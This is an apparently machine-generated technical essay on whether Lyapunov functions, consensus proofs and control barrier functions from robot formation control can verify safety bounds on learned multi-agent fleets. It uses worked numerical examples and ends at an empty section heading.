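# Can Lyapunov arguments from robot formation control verify bounds on learned multi-agent systems?

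## What a Lyapunov argument proves, and what a learned fleet would need from it

A Lyapunov argument proves how a moving system will behave in the long run without working out its motion. The mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published the method in 1892. It involves finding a quantity, often something like energy, that can only fall as the system moves. A system that starts with little of that quantity can then never reach a state that has a lot of it. Control engineers use such arguments to prove that a team of robots will settle into a formation and hold it.

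The classical proofs concern controllers that a person wrote as a formula. Many robots now act on a neural network's output, and some groups of software agents run on language models and coordinate by sending each other text. Whether a Lyapunov argument can show that such a fleet stays within safe bounds depends on the argument's assumptions, which are easiest to see with a single vehicle.

### One vehicle on a sloping road

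Suppose that only the vehicle's sideways distance x from the middle of the road matters, in metres. This number is the *state*: the information that, together with the vehicle's actions, settles what happens next. The *dynamics* are the rule by which the state changes. Let the road fall away on both sides, so that a vehicle off the middle drifts outwards at x³ metres per second, and let steering add a sideways speed u. The dynamics are then dx/dt = u + x³. The *policy* is the rule by which the vehicle turns what it observes into an action. Here it is u = −x, so the vehicle steers back harder the further out it is. Putting the policy into the dynamics gives the *closed loop*, which runs by itself with no choices left open:

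dx/dt = −x + x³

Tedrake (2024) works through this equation as an abstract example in *Underactuated Robotics*, a set of MIT course notes. Half a metre from the middle, the vehicle moves back at 0.375 metres per second. At exactly one metre, steering and slope cancel. Further out, the slope's effect is stronger than the steering and the vehicle leaves the road.

A *Lyapunov function* V gives every state a non-negative number that is zero only at the target and falls along every motion. For the vehicle, V = x²/2 will do. Its rate of change follows from the chain rule:

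dV/dt = x · dx/dt = −x² + x⁴

This is negative everywhere between −1 and 1 except at the middle, so V is a Lyapunov function only on that stretch. A *sublevel set* of V contains all the states at which V is at most some chosen number. If the number is 1/3, the set is a strip reaching about 0.82 metres to either side of the middle. The strip is *forward-invariant*, meaning that the vehicle never leaves it once inside. The proof takes three steps.

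1. The vehicle starts in the strip, so V starts at 1/3 or below.
2. The vehicle moves without jumps, so V changes without jumps too. To leave, V would have to reach 1/3 and then climb past it.
3. At both edges of the strip, where V equals 1/3, dV/dt is −2/9. V is falling there, so it cannot climb past, and the vehicle stays in.

None of these steps uses the vehicle's actual path, which is useful because for most systems nobody can write the path down. Even a pendulum with friction has no convenient formula for its angle over time, as Tedrake points out, yet two lines of algebra show that its energy never rises. To get the same assurance from testing, we would have to start the vehicle from each of the infinitely many points in the strip and watch every run forever. Real tests sample some starting points and stop after a while. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan,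 2022) uses *certificate* to mean Lyapunov functions and related functions, such as the barrier functions that engineers use to keep a system out of forbidden states.

### Converging, staying in bounds, and staying in bounds in a crosswind

People often use "stable" for several different claims. One is that the system converges, as when a vehicle approaches the middle of the road. Another is that it stays in bounds, as when the vehicle never leaves the road. Neither claim implies the other. A vehicle parked near the edge of the road stays in bounds but never approaches the middle, and a vehicle that ends up in the middle may have left the road on the way.

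Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, draw this line with two terms from computer science. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually does. They count avoiding collisions as safety and reaching a formation as liveness. A proof that the robots reach their formation therefore does not show that they never collide on the way there.

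A Lyapunov argument can also prove that the system stays in bounds when something pushes it, such as a crosswind of up to 0.25 metres per second in either direction. Tedrake adds such a term to the equation and shows that the 0.82-metre strip remains forward-invariant. The margin is thin, because the worst wind raises dV/dt at the edge from −0.222 to −0.018. The vehicle also no longer converges to the middle. A steady wind of that strength holds it about 27 centimetres away, so a narrower strip of 25 centimetres is no longer forward-invariant. A wind of 0.4 metres per second pushes the vehicle off the road from every starting point within a metre of the middle, so the bound is guaranteed only if the disturbance never exceeds the assumed maximum.

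In 1989 the mathematician Eduardo Sontag introduced a general form of this claim, *input-to-state stability*. In words, the state stays within a fading effect of its start plus an amount that depends on the size of the disturbance. Mironchenko (2024), in *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory*, gives it as one inequality, where d stands for the disturbance:

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(largest |d|)

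The term β shrinks to zero with time, and the term γ, the gain, grows with the disturbance and is zero when there is none. The vehicle on the level road, with equation dx/dt = −x + d, has this property because its distance from the middle never exceeds e^(−t) times its starting distance plus the strongest wind. The vehicle on the sloping road does not, because the inequality has to hold from every starting point, and a vehicle that starts more than one metre from the middle does not return, even without wind. In *Remarks on input to state stability of perturbed gradient flows*, Sontag (2021) summarises the property in practical terms: if the disturbance is bounded, small or fading, so is the state. This is the claim that matters for a fleet, because each robot's neighbours are part of what disturbs it.

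The theorems also ask for a degree of smoothness, usually in terms of a *Lipschitz constant*, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input. A policy π has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

|π(y) − π(x)| ≤ L · |y − x|

holds for all pairs of states x and y. The policy u = −x has a constant of 1. A policy that steers hard left whenever the vehicle is right of the middle, and hard right whenever it is left of it, has no finite constant, because its output jumps at the middle. Mironchenko assumes a Lipschitz condition on the dynamics so that exactly one trajectory leaves each starting state, and without that guarantee it is not always clear which motion a proof is about.

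### Two kinds of learned fleet

The more familiar kind of learned fleet consists of robots or vehicles, with a neural network that supplies their policy or helps to coordinate them. The largest example in use is probably in Amazon's warehouses. Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, in a network of more than 300 sites, and that a family of neural networks called DeepFleet would coordinate the robots' movements and cut their travel time by 10%. Amazon's scientists report that DeepFleet already helps to assign tasks to robots and route them around congestion. It works at a higher level than the robots' own motion, which follows algorithms that Amazon knows. Simulating those algorithms for a couple of thousand robots faster than real time would take too much computing power, so a network trained on past traffic predicts the robots' movements instead.

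*DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, describes each robot by its position on a grid, its heading, its goal and whether it carries a load. A robot can move forward, turn, load, unload or wait. Even with so few actions, hundreds of robots get in each other's way and cause congestion, deadlocks and waves of stop-and-go traffic. *DeepFleet* tests four networks on a week of data from seven warehouse floors, predicting 60 seconds ahead. The network that located robots most accurately missed their true paths by 8.7 metres on average, after allowing for differences in timing, and predicted the share of time that robots lose to congestion to within 3.4% of the true value. The largest congestion error among the four networks was 187%.

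The other kind of learned fleet consists of language-model agents. Each agent reads and writes text and perhaps runs programs, and its output becomes part of the other agents' input. The system can still be treated as a closed loop. Its state includes every agent's conversation so far and any files they share, and its bounds might be a spending limit or a permitted range for the agents' answers. But this state has no obvious measure of distance, since two instructions that differ only by the word "not" are nearly identical as text and opposite in effect.

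### The argument for transfer, premise by premise

The case for carrying Lyapunov arguments over to learned fleets rests on six premises.

1. Someone can write down the fleet's state and the set of safe states.
2. Engineers know the dynamics, including every agent's policy.
3. The certificate's condition holds at every state in the region concerned.
4. Conditions on single agents combine into a condition on the whole fleet.
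5. The policy is regular enough for the theorem.
6. The agents stay as they were at certification.

The conclusion that the fleet stays within its bounds holds only as far as all six premises do. Some premises can fail partially. On the sloping road, the condition holds only within a metre of the middle, and the proof is sound there. An error in the dynamics may only widen the bound, but the argument proves nothing unless we know how large that error can be.

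For robots, the first premise usually holds. Garg and colleagues combine the states of all the robots into one list of numbers and write the collision rule as a condition on that list, which requires every pair of robots to be more than a set distance apart. Rules about language-model agents are harder to write this way, because although a spending limit has a formula, a rule such as "do not mislead the customer" does not.

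Knowing the dynamics is a harder requirement to meet. In Garg and colleagues' comparison, two main routes to a guarantee, safety filters and learned certificates, both require it. An engineer who has a network's weights knows the policy exactly, though in a form that is hard to reason about, but a company that rents a language model over the internet doesn't have the weights. A learned model of the surroundings can replace missing equations only if its errors have an upper bound. The 8.7-metre error in *DeepFleet* is an average, which is good enough for planning traffic but can't support a proof because it doesn't limit the worst case.

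Researchers often fall back on testing for the third premise. They can train a neural network to serve as the certificate by penalising violations of the condition at a large number of sampled states. Dawson and colleagues warn that zero violations in the sample is only statistical evidence that the certificate is valid. Sampling densely enough to fix this is impractical for a large fleet. With ten test values for each number in the state, a robot with four numbers requires 10,000 points, and a hundred such robots require 10^400.

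Hence the attraction of certifying one agent at a time, which is sound only if the fourth premise holds. Mironchenko gives a small counterexample:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₂x₁²

dx₂/dt = −x₂

Each part is stable on its own. With x₂ at zero, x₁ decays to zero from any starting value, and x₂ decays to zero whatever x₁ does. The combined system can still diverge. If both start at 2, solving the equations shows that x₁ goes to infinity after about 0.35 units of time, while x₂ is still decreasing. If both start at 1, they decay to zero, so a few trials from small starting values would have missed the problem. The combined proof also needs a limit on how strongly the parts act on each other.

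Regularity, the fifth premise, means different things for different fleets. Robots that hop between grid points and agents that take turns writing both move in jumps, so the second step of the proof above fails for them. A discrete version replaces it with the condition that V must not increase from one step to the next. That version can tolerate a discontinuous policy, but a Lipschitz constant is still valuable because it limits how much can change between a checked state and its unchecked neighbours. A language model that generates one word at a time can produce a different word, and then a different action, after a very small change in its input.

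The last premise conflicts with the reason for using learning. Amazon promotes DeepFleet as a system that "learns and improves over time". In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots pool their experience to update a shared policy, which then returns to the whole fleet. The researchers tested each policy they evaluated in 120 trials on two robots that had supplied no training data. Those trials are evidence about performance, but a certificate for the previous policy would not cover the new one, because changing the policy changes the closed loop. On the sloping road, suppose that retraining halves the steering to u = −x/2, perhaps for a smoother ride. The point where slope and steering cancel then moves in from 1 metre to 0.71 metres, and a vehicle at the edge of the old 0.82-metre strip drifts off the road.

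## How formation control proves that a robot team converges

In the sloping road example, the quantity that decreased was half the squared distance from the middle. Robots can form the right shape anywhere, so a formation has no fixed point to measure from. The proofs instead use a measure of how far the robots are from agreeing with one another. In the simplest case, the robots must all meet at a single point. Giving each robot a fixed offset from that point turns the meeting into a formation.

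### Three robots on a line

A *consensus protocol* is a rule by which each agent repeatedly moves its value towards those of its neighbours, meaning the agents that it can see or hear. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2006), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, give the standard version for robots that take up any commanded speed at once:

dxᵢ/dt = sum of (xⱼ − xᵢ) over the neighbours j of robot i

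For example, three robots might be on a line at 0, 3 and 9 metres. The middle robot and each outer robot can see each other, but the outer two cannot. The first robot then moves forward at 3 metres per second. The middle robot has one neighbour 3 metres behind it and another 6 metres ahead, so it also moves forward at 3 metres per second. The last robot moves back at 6 metres per second.

The rule for the whole team is dx/dt = −Lx, where L is the *graph Laplacian*, the matrix that records which robots listen to which. Its rows in this example are (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1). Each diagonal entry is the number of neighbours a robot has, and each −1 marks a link.

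Across each link the two robots approach each other at equal speeds, so the team's average position stays at 4 metres. That makes the average a usable target. Let V be half the sum of the robots' squared distances from it:

V = ½ (4² + 1² + 5²) = 21

By the chain rule, V changes at minus the sum of the squared gaps across the links:

dV/dt = −(3² + 6²) = −45

This rate is never positive. It is zero only when the two robots in each linked pair are in the same place. If the links connect the whole team, all the robots must then be in the same place.

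The eigenvalues of L show how fast V must fall. An eigenvalue λ belongs to a pattern of positions that keeps its form under the protocol and shrinks at rate λ. For the three robots the eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 3. The zero belongs to the pattern in which all the robots share a position and nobody moves. The 1 belongs to a pattern in which the outer robots sit at equal distances on either side of the middle one. The 3 belongs to a pattern in which the middle robot is off to one side and the outer two are half as far off to the other. Every disagreement is a mixture of the last two patterns, so it shrinks at least as fast as the slower of them:

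dV/dt ≤ −2λ₂V

Here λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue, and the factor of two appears because V is made of squares. The guaranteed rate for the three robots is −2 × 1 × 21 = −42. The actual rate of −45 is a little faster because a small part of their disagreement is in the quicker pattern. After five seconds, V is below 0.001 and every robot is within five centimetres of the 4-metre mark.

The same inequality makes the set of positions with V at most 21 forward-invariant, so no robot ever gets more than √42, or about 6.5 metres, from the average position.

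To get into formation, each robot is given a fixed offset, and the team agrees on position minus offset. For example, three robots that should stand two metres apart can have offsets of −2, 0 and 2. If their positions minus offsets start at 2, 3 and 7, the protocol brings all three values to 4, and the robots finish at 2, 4 and 6 metres. Olfati-Saber and colleagues note that the offsets do not affect the stability analysis, because they only add a constant to each robot's speed. In the plane, the robots run the protocol on each coordinate separately.

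Convergence does not rule out collisions. If the offsets were 2, 0 and −2, the robots would have to finish in reverse order. V would fall the whole time, even though robots on a single line can only reverse their order by driving through each other.

### Delays, and links that do harm

Robots act on measurements that are slightly old. Reza Olfati-Saber and Richard Murray worked out how old they may be in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (2004). If every position in the rule is τ seconds out of date, including the robot's own, a team with fixed two-way links reaches its average exactly when

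τ < π/(2λₙ)

where λₙ is the largest eigenvalue. For the three robots this is π/6, or about 0.52 seconds. The limit comes from the fastest pattern, whose size y follows dy/dt = −3y(t − τ). At a delay of π/6 seconds, the swing y = cos 3t satisfies this equation exactly. Each correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late, just in time to keep the swing going, and with a longer delay the swing grows.

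How the robots are linked therefore affects both speed and tolerance of delay. The formulas give these values for a team of 100:

| Links among 100 robots | λ₂ | Time for disagreement to halve, at worst | Delay limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a line | 0.00099 | 12 minutes | 0.39 s |
| All to one hub | 1 | 0.7 s | 0.016 s |
| Each to every other | 100 | 0.007 s | 0.016 s |

If the robots responded less strongly to every gap, they could tolerate a longer delay, but agreement would slow in the same proportion. A few long-range links make agreement much faster. In a simulation by Olfati-Saber and colleagues, 100 agents with 300 links agreed about 22 times faster when some of the links ran between randomly chosen agents than when all of them joined near neighbours. Whether a disturbance grows as it travels down a long line is a separate question, called string stability.

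The delay limit also depends on which measurements are late. *Stability of continuous-time distributed consensus algorithms* (Moreau, 2008) proves that a team converges under any fixed delay if each robot knows its own current position and only the values it receives from others are delayed. However, the robots' average position may then change, so the proof no longer establishes where they will meet.

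Vehicles with inertia need a further test. Olfati-Saber and colleagues describe one by Fax and Murray for identical vehicles with linear dynamics. A controller stabilises a formation of n such vehicles exactly when it stabilises n separate one-vehicle systems. There is one system for each eigenvalue of a version of L, and the vehicle's measurement is multiplied by that eigenvalue. In a six-vehicle example with a delay, the controller had reasonable stability margins for one vehicle and smaller ones for the formation. Giving vehicle 1 an extra measurement, its position relative to vehicle 6, made the formation unstable.

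That example matters for learned policies because many neural networks continually adjust the weight given to each neighbour. These adjustments change L, and a controller that is stable for one L can be unstable for another, even when the change gives a robot more information.

### When the links change

Robots also lose sight of each other and find new neighbours. As long as the links are two-way and connect the whole team at every moment, the proof still holds, because the formula for V doesn't contain L. Olfati-Saber and colleagues call V a common Lyapunov function for all these networks. The smallest λ₂ among them then determines the guaranteed speed of convergence.

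This relies on the team's average staying constant, but it doesn't under a popular variant of the protocol, in which each agent replaces its value at each step with the plain average of its own and its neighbours' values. An agent with many neighbours then has more influence than one with few, so the team's average shifts. *On the Nonexistence of Quadratic Lyapunov Functions for Consensus Algorithms* (Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis, 2007) proves that no quadratic Lyapunov function (one built from squares and products of the agents' values, as V is) works for all connected two-way networks of eight or more agents.

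Their counterexample has eight agents with the values 5, 2, 2, 2, 0, −3, −3 and −5. The agent at 5 is linked to the three at 2, the agent at −5 is linked to the two at −3, and the agents at 5 and −5 are both linked to the one at 0. After one round of averaging, the values are 2.2, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 0, −4, −4 and −2.75. The three agents at 2 moved outwards because each averaged its value only with that of the agent at 5, and the two at −3 did so because each averaged only with the agent at −5. The sum of squared distances from the average rose from 80 to about 80.68.

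The example rules out only one function, but Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis use a symmetry argument to rule out every quadratic one. Suppose some quadratic function never rose on any of these networks. Renaming the agents would give another such function, and so would adding up the functions from all possible renamings. The sum stays the same however the agents are named, and the only quadratic functions with that property that are zero at agreement are multiples of the squared distance from the average. The example shows that this distance can rise, which contradicts the assumption.

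The gap between the team's highest and lowest values shows that the team still converges. In the example, it fell from 10 to 7.5. The gap can never widen, because an agent that averages cannot end up above the highest value it used or below the lowest. *Consensus in non-commutative spaces* (2010) traces the argument to early work by Tsitsiklis and calls the non-quadratic form of the function essential to the analysis of consensus. The gap has kinks when a different agent becomes the highest or lowest, but the proof doesn't need a derivative.

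The range may stay level for a while, so Moreau has to show that it eventually falls. He assumes that the links have bounded strength and that one agent's influence can reach all the others through the links active in any window of T seconds. The links need not be two-way, and the team need not be connected at any one moment. Moreau first shows that the influential agent cannot reach either end of the original range. During the first window, it pulls at least one other agent away from the ends. Those two pull in a third during the next window, and so on. After n − 1 windows, all n agents lie within a strictly smaller range, and the same argument applies to that range.

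In the plane, the range is replaced by the *convex hull*, the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the robots. Moreau's 2005 theorem covers robots that move in steps. If each robot moves to a point strictly inside the hull of its own and its neighbours' positions, the hull of the whole team shrinks. *On Conditions for Convergence to Consensus* (2008) relaxes this requirement. Under its conditions, only the robots at one corner of the team's hull need to move inwards. Angeli and Bliman, in *Stability of leaderless multi-agent systems. Extension of a result by Moreau*, allow for bounded delays and drop the requirement that robots stay within the convex hull. The hull conditions are still used, for instance in *Distributed Multi-Step Model Predictive Control for Consensus* (2026), where each robot plans several steps ahead.

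For the three robots on their line, the range gives a tighter bound on position (0 to 9 metres) than V does (about −2.5 to 10.5 metres).

The range argument is also the most promising of these proofs for learned agents, because it restricts the update rule so little. The convergence theorem that Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis quote has three conditions. Each agent takes a weighted average of its own value and those it receives, every weight it uses is above some fixed minimum, and the links connect the team over every time window of a set length. A neural network could choose the weights at each step, even discontinuously, and nobody would need to analyse it, so long as ordinary code enforced the minimum and made the weights sum to one. But the guarantee would cover only that narrow form of policy, and Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis warn that the bounds on convergence time derived from the range are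 usually far too conservative.

### Formations held by distance alone

Offsets such as "two metres north of you" are useful only to robots that agree on where north is. Garcia de Marina (2020) notes in *Maneuvering and robustness issues in undirected displacement-consensus-based formation control* that neighbouring robots must share a coordinate frame or know how their frames differ. If the formation is defined by target distances instead, each robot can work in its own frame, without a compass.

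The distances that the robots hold must determine the formation's shape. Four robots that hold only the four side lengths of a square can still shift into a diamond, but a fifth distance, along a diagonal, prevents this. A formation is *rigid* if it cannot change shape while the robots hold these distances. In the plane, n robots need at least 2n − 3 distances for the standard kind of rigidity, which also rules out very small distortions.

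Each robot then moves according to how wrong its distances are:

dxᵢ/dt = sum of (xⱼ − xᵢ) · (|xⱼ − xᵢ|² − dᵢⱼ²) over the neighbours j

Here dᵢⱼ is the target distance. This looks like the consensus protocol with a weight on each link, except that the weight is negative when two robots are too close, so they move apart. Negative weights rule out the range argument. The proof uses a different quantity, a quarter of the sum of the squared errors in the squared distances:

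φ = ¼ · sum of (|xⱼ − xᵢ|² − dᵢⱼ²)² over the links

The rule moves every robot in the direction that reduces φ fastest, so φ falls until its slope is zero.

The slope of φ can also be zero at shapes other than the target. Krick, Broucke and Francis prove in *Stabilization of Infinitesimally Rigid Formations of Multi-Robot Networks* that the robots converge to the target shape if they start close enough to it, and show that the rule has other resting points. Robots that start in a straight line stay on it forever, because every pull and push acts along the line. If three robots should form a triangle with one-metre sides but start in a line, they can come to rest with neighbours 58 centimetres apart and the end robots 1.15 metres apart, where φ stays at 0.25. A small sideways nudge to the middle robot would grow, so random tests would almost never find this resting point.

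For three or more robots, a rule of this type cannot give both a rigid shape and convergence from everywhere. Dimarogonas and Johansson (2010), in *Further Results on the Stability of Distance-Based Multi-Robot Formations*, recall their earlier result that such rules converge from everywhere if and only if the links form a tree, a connected network without loops. A tree on n robots has n − 1 links, fewer than the 2n − 3 that rigidity needs. Recent work still aims for local convergence. *Formation control from the generic combinatorial viewpoint* (2026) defines the task as reaching a copy of the target shape close to the target itself. Theran, Zelazo and Sidman (2025), in *A geometric view of formation control with application to directed sensing*, give a simple numerical test for local convergence when robots do not all see each other.

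Krick and colleagues also found a gap in an earlier proof. It relied on a theorem about bounded sets, but the set of correct formations is unbounded because the right shape can be anywhere in the plane. They repaired the proof by treating the team's centre separately. The centre never moves under the exact rule, but treating it separately matters a great deal once the rule is slightly wrong.

### Two robots that disagree by a centimetre

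Both robots on a link are responsible for its length. Suppose robots A and B share one side of the one-metre triangle, but A aims for 1 metre and B for 99 centimetres. The triangle settles into a slightly wrong shape, and *Undirected Rigid Formations are Problematic* (Mou, Morse and colleagues, 2015) proves that, for almost any small mismatch, the team also ends up moving in a circle at constant speed for ever.

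In the triangle, B's shorter target adds a pull of about 2 centimetres per second towards A, with no matching pull on A. The distances adjust until the shape stops changing and no side is wrong by more than about half a centimetre. The unmatched pull remains, and it moves the centre of the triangle at a third of that speed. It also turns the triangle, because it acts along one side and not through the centre. Since the pull and the turning are both steady, the centre moves in a circle with a radius of about 1.15 metres, going round once every 18 minutes. With half the mismatch, the circle would be about the same size and take twice as long.

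In special cases the turning effect cancels out, and the team either stops or drifts in a straight line. In three dimensions, Mou and colleagues expect the team to move along a helix.

*Controlling rigid formations of mobile agents under inconsistent measurements* (Garcia de Marina, Cao and Jayawardhana, 2016) shows that the usual link between exponential convergence and robustness holds for the distances between robots but not for their positions. The distance errors converge exponentially, so a small mismatch in the robots' measurements leaves them small. But a proof of this convergence covers only the distances, so it doesn't limit where the team goes.

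Formations with offsets have the same weakness. Garcia de Marina shows that if the robots' sensors have small errors that differ from one another, the team settles into a distorted shape that travels. If the three robots should stand two metres apart and the first robot's sensor overstates distances by 1%, the equations give spacings within about 1.3 centimetres of the target and a steady drift of 6.6 millimetres per second, or 24 metres in an hour. If all three sensors had the same 1% error, the spacing would shrink by 2 centimetres and the team would stand still. Garcia de Marina also finds that much larger errors, even identical ones, can make the robots' positions grow exponentially.

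A learned policy that imitates one of these rules is likely to have this kind of error. Two robots that run the same network see their link from opposite ends, so they feed it different inputs, and ordinary training does not force the two outputs to be equal and opposite. A small average error on test data would not rule out drift, because the part of the outputs that fails to cancel keeps pushing the team in the same direction. The team could hold its shape to within a centimetre, pass every test of the distances between robots, and still leave its permitted area.

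An engineer can reduce the problem by restricting the network to output only a number that depends on the distance between two robots, then multiplying that number by their relative position. The pulls then cancel for any network weights, provided both robots measure the same distance. For sensors that disagree, Garcia de Marina and colleagues let one robot on each link estimate the disagreement and correct for it. They prove exponential convergence when the disagreement is made up of a constant and waves of known frequencies, and the unwanted circling disappeared in experiments with wheeled robots. *Distributed Geometric Optimization and Control of Rigid Differential-Drive Formations from Relative-Position Measurements* (2026) notes that other engineers introduce mismatches on purpose to steer a formation.

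None of these methods bounds the team's position against every disturbance. *Adaptive stabilization of a leaderless bearing-constrained formation with disturbances* (2026) studies robots that hold the directions to their neighbours. Its controller cancels disturbances that distort those directions, but not those that push the whole team one way. A controller can keep the team in a particular area only if at least one robot has the area's location. *Distributed Geometric Optimization and Control* gives one robot an absolute position and uses that position to control the team's centre as well as its shape and orientation. A certificate that the team stays in a bounded area must include the team's centre in its state.

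### What the proofs use

All of these arguments start from a known, simple update rule. Most assume that a robot reaches its chosen speed instantly. *Multi-Agent Distributed Coordination Control* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2013) surveys extensions to agents with inertia, more complicated linear dynamics, and nonlinear dynamics that meet a global Lipschitz condition. Each extension still starts from an equation for the agent. The range argument needs the least, but it still requires showing that the agent's next value lies within the permitted range.

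The states must also be numbers, or points in a space where averages and distances make sense, because V is calculated from squared distances and the range from the highest and lowest values. Positions, speeds and temperature estimates meet this requirement. Written plans don't, because they have no natural average or distance. For example, a route halfway between "go round the building to the left" and "go round it to the right" would run through the building.

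Finally, every agent has to follow the rule. Olfati-Saber and colleagues consider an agent that keeps its value unchanged. If the third robot on the line stays at 9 metres, the other two join it there instead of meeting at the team's average of 4. If the first robot also stays at 0, the middle one stops at 4.5 and the three never agree. The range argument still holds, so all three stay between 0 and 9. It fails against a Byzantine agent, which can send any values and therefore calls for defences such as trimming filters. If the third robot stayed at 9 but reported its position as 1,000, the other two would move towards 1,000 metres.

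## Keeping robots apart: barrier functions and safety filters

The Lyapunov function V in the formation proofs has no term for the clearance between robots, so it can fall to zero even as robots collide. *HI-GVF* (2025), a method that lets a person steer a robot formation, adds a separate collision-avoidance layer because its formation rule tends to keep the robots apart but doesn't guarantee it.

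A bound on behaviour, such as "never closer than one metre", is a claim that some set of states is forward-invariant: robots that start in the set never leave it, whatever they are trying to do. An engineer could look for a Lyapunov function with a sublevel set that fits inside the safe set, but *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) argues that this is too restrictive. A Lyapunov function makes every smaller sublevel set invariant as well, so a robot that has made progress towards its goal could never give up any of that progress, even to go round an obstacle. A *barrier function* h, which is non-negative on the safe set and negative outside it, requires only the safe set itself to be invariant.

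### From the edge of the safe set to its interior

The mathematician Mitio Nagumo found the exact condition for invariance in the 1940s. If h is smooth, the set where h ≥ 0 is forward-invariant exactly when

dh/dt ≥ 0 at every state where h = 0

For the 0.82-metre strip on the sloping road, h is 1/3 − x²/2, and it rises at a rate of 2/9 at both edges. The theorem also requires the slope of h to be nonzero on the boundary. Suppose a robot must stay where x ≥ 0, and an engineer chooses h = x³. Then dh/dt is 3x² · dx/dt, which is zero at the boundary however fast the robot is driving out, so a robot that leaves the region would still pass the test.

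Nagumo's condition is enough to check a finished controller, but it gives little help in designing one because it applies only at the edge. Some early barrier methods required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere, which would stop two robots from ever coming closer together than they already were. The modern condition is

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. It relaxes the ban on approaching the boundary. Inside the safe set h may fall, but no faster than α(h), and this allowance shrinks to nothing at the edge, where Nagumo's condition applies again. With α(h) = γh, h always stays at or above h(0)e^(−γt), which never reaches zero. If γ is 1 per second, two robots with 2 metres to spare may close the gap at 2 metres per second, and with 50 centimetres to spare they may close it at half a metre per second. A larger γ allows a faster approach and a later intervention.

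Outside the safe set, α(h) is negative, so the condition forces h to rise and a robot that noise has pushed over the boundary heads back. The condition is also only mildly restrictive. Ames and colleagues report a theorem that if h meets the same requirement on its slope and some controller can keep a closed and bounded safe set invariant, then h satisfies the condition on that set for some α.

### A filter around a policy that nobody has analysed

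A *control barrier function* is a barrier function for which at least one available action satisfies the condition at every state. It allows an engineer to keep a robot safe without analysing its policy. At each instant, a *safety filter* takes the action û that the policy proposes and solves a small optimisation problem:

choose u to minimise |u − û|², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

In most robot models the action enters the equations of motion linearly, so a straight edge separates the actions that meet the condition from those that don't. The filter passes û on unchanged if it is on the allowed side, and otherwise replaces it with the nearest point on the edge. For example, if γ = 1 and a robot is 50 centimetres from a wall, its policy might output a velocity of 2 metres per second towards the wall and 1 metre per second along it. The filter would cut the speed towards the wall to 0.5 metres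 per second and leave the speed along it unchanged.

This calculation doesn't depend on how the policy arrived at û. The Robotarium, a robot testbed that researchers operate remotely, relies on this. *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium* (2016) describes how the testbed runs a filter alongside whatever controller the user supplies. According to *The Robotarium* (2016), the filter updates more than 30 times a second, and ten robots swapped positions with the filter active. The user's controller could be a neural network, but the theorem requires the filtered action to be locally Lipschitz, and some neural policies violate this condition.

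The filter removes half of the second premise. Engineers no longer need to know every agent's policy, but they still need to know the robots' dynamics, because these determine how h responds to an action. A filter on a language model's output would need some substitute for those dynamics.

### Two robots closing at four metres per second

Robots need room to stop, so distance alone is a poor barrier. Two robots can be several metres apart and already moving too fast to avoid each other. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, build the stopping distance into h. Their robots command accelerations up to a limit a. What matters for a pair is the speed s at which the gap between them is closing, since relative motion sideways only turns them around each other. If both brake fully, they lose closing speed at a rate of a₁ + a₂ and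 use up s²/(2(a₁ + a₂)) metres. For a distance d and a required clearance D, the barrier is

h = √(2(a₁ + a₂)(d − D)) − s

Suppose the robots are 5 metres apart, must stay at least 1 metre apart, and can each brake at 1 metre per second squared. The square root is √(2 · 2 · 4) = 4, so they may approach each other at no more than 4 metres per second. From that speed they take 2 seconds and 4 metres to stop, which leaves 1 metre between them. At a distance of 2 metres the limit is 2 metres per second, and at 1 metre it is zero.

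Wang and colleagues use α(h) = γh³, which restricts the robots more as they approach the boundary. With γ = 1 and the robots 5 metres apart, a closing speed of 2 metres per second gives h = 2, and the filter allows any acceleration the motors can produce. At 3 metres per second, h is 1 and the closing speed must fall by at least 0.5 metres per second every second. At 4 metres per second, both robots must brake fully.

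Wang and colleagues avoid the need for a central computer to decide which robot brakes by dividing the requirement between the robots in proportion to their braking ability. Two identical robots take half each, so at a closing speed of 3 metres per second each brakes at 0.25 metres per second squared. If one can brake at 1.5 and the other at 0.5, the closing-speed limit is still 4 metres per second, but they brake at 0.375 and 0.125. The two parts add up to the original condition, so the pair is safe if each robot meets its own part. Each robot needs to know the other's braking limit, but not what the other's policy proposes. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2016), an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes a version in which robots estimate this limit from their neighbours' movements.

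Each robot can also ignore others that are far enough away. For two robots that each have a top speed of 2 metres per second, that distance is 8.8 metres under the formula in the 2017 paper. In a group of 100, the calculation for one robot took 8 milliseconds on a laptop, compared with 238 milliseconds for a central calculation covering the whole group. However, in simulations of 20 robots swapping places across a circle, the robots slowed down more near each other and took longer when they had no central coordination.

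The guarantee fails if one robot doesn't do its share of the braking. Suppose two robots drive towards each other at 2 metres per second from 5 metres apart, and only one brakes. They breach the 1-metre clearance after 1.2 seconds, and their centres meet 0.4 seconds later. A robot that must avoid the breach alone has to keep the closing speed at that distance below √(2 · 1 · 4), or about 2.8 metres per second. This limit assumes that the other robot holds a constant velocity. If the other accelerates towards it at 1 metre per second squared, full braking only keeps the closing speed constant.

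A robot therefore has to know which of its neighbours share the work of avoiding collisions. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) points out that treating every neighbour as uncooperative makes robots too cautious, while treating an obstacle as a cooperative robot can cause a collision. The learned policies in a fleet can be arbitrary, but every robot needs a working filter that its policy cannot override.

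### When no action is allowed

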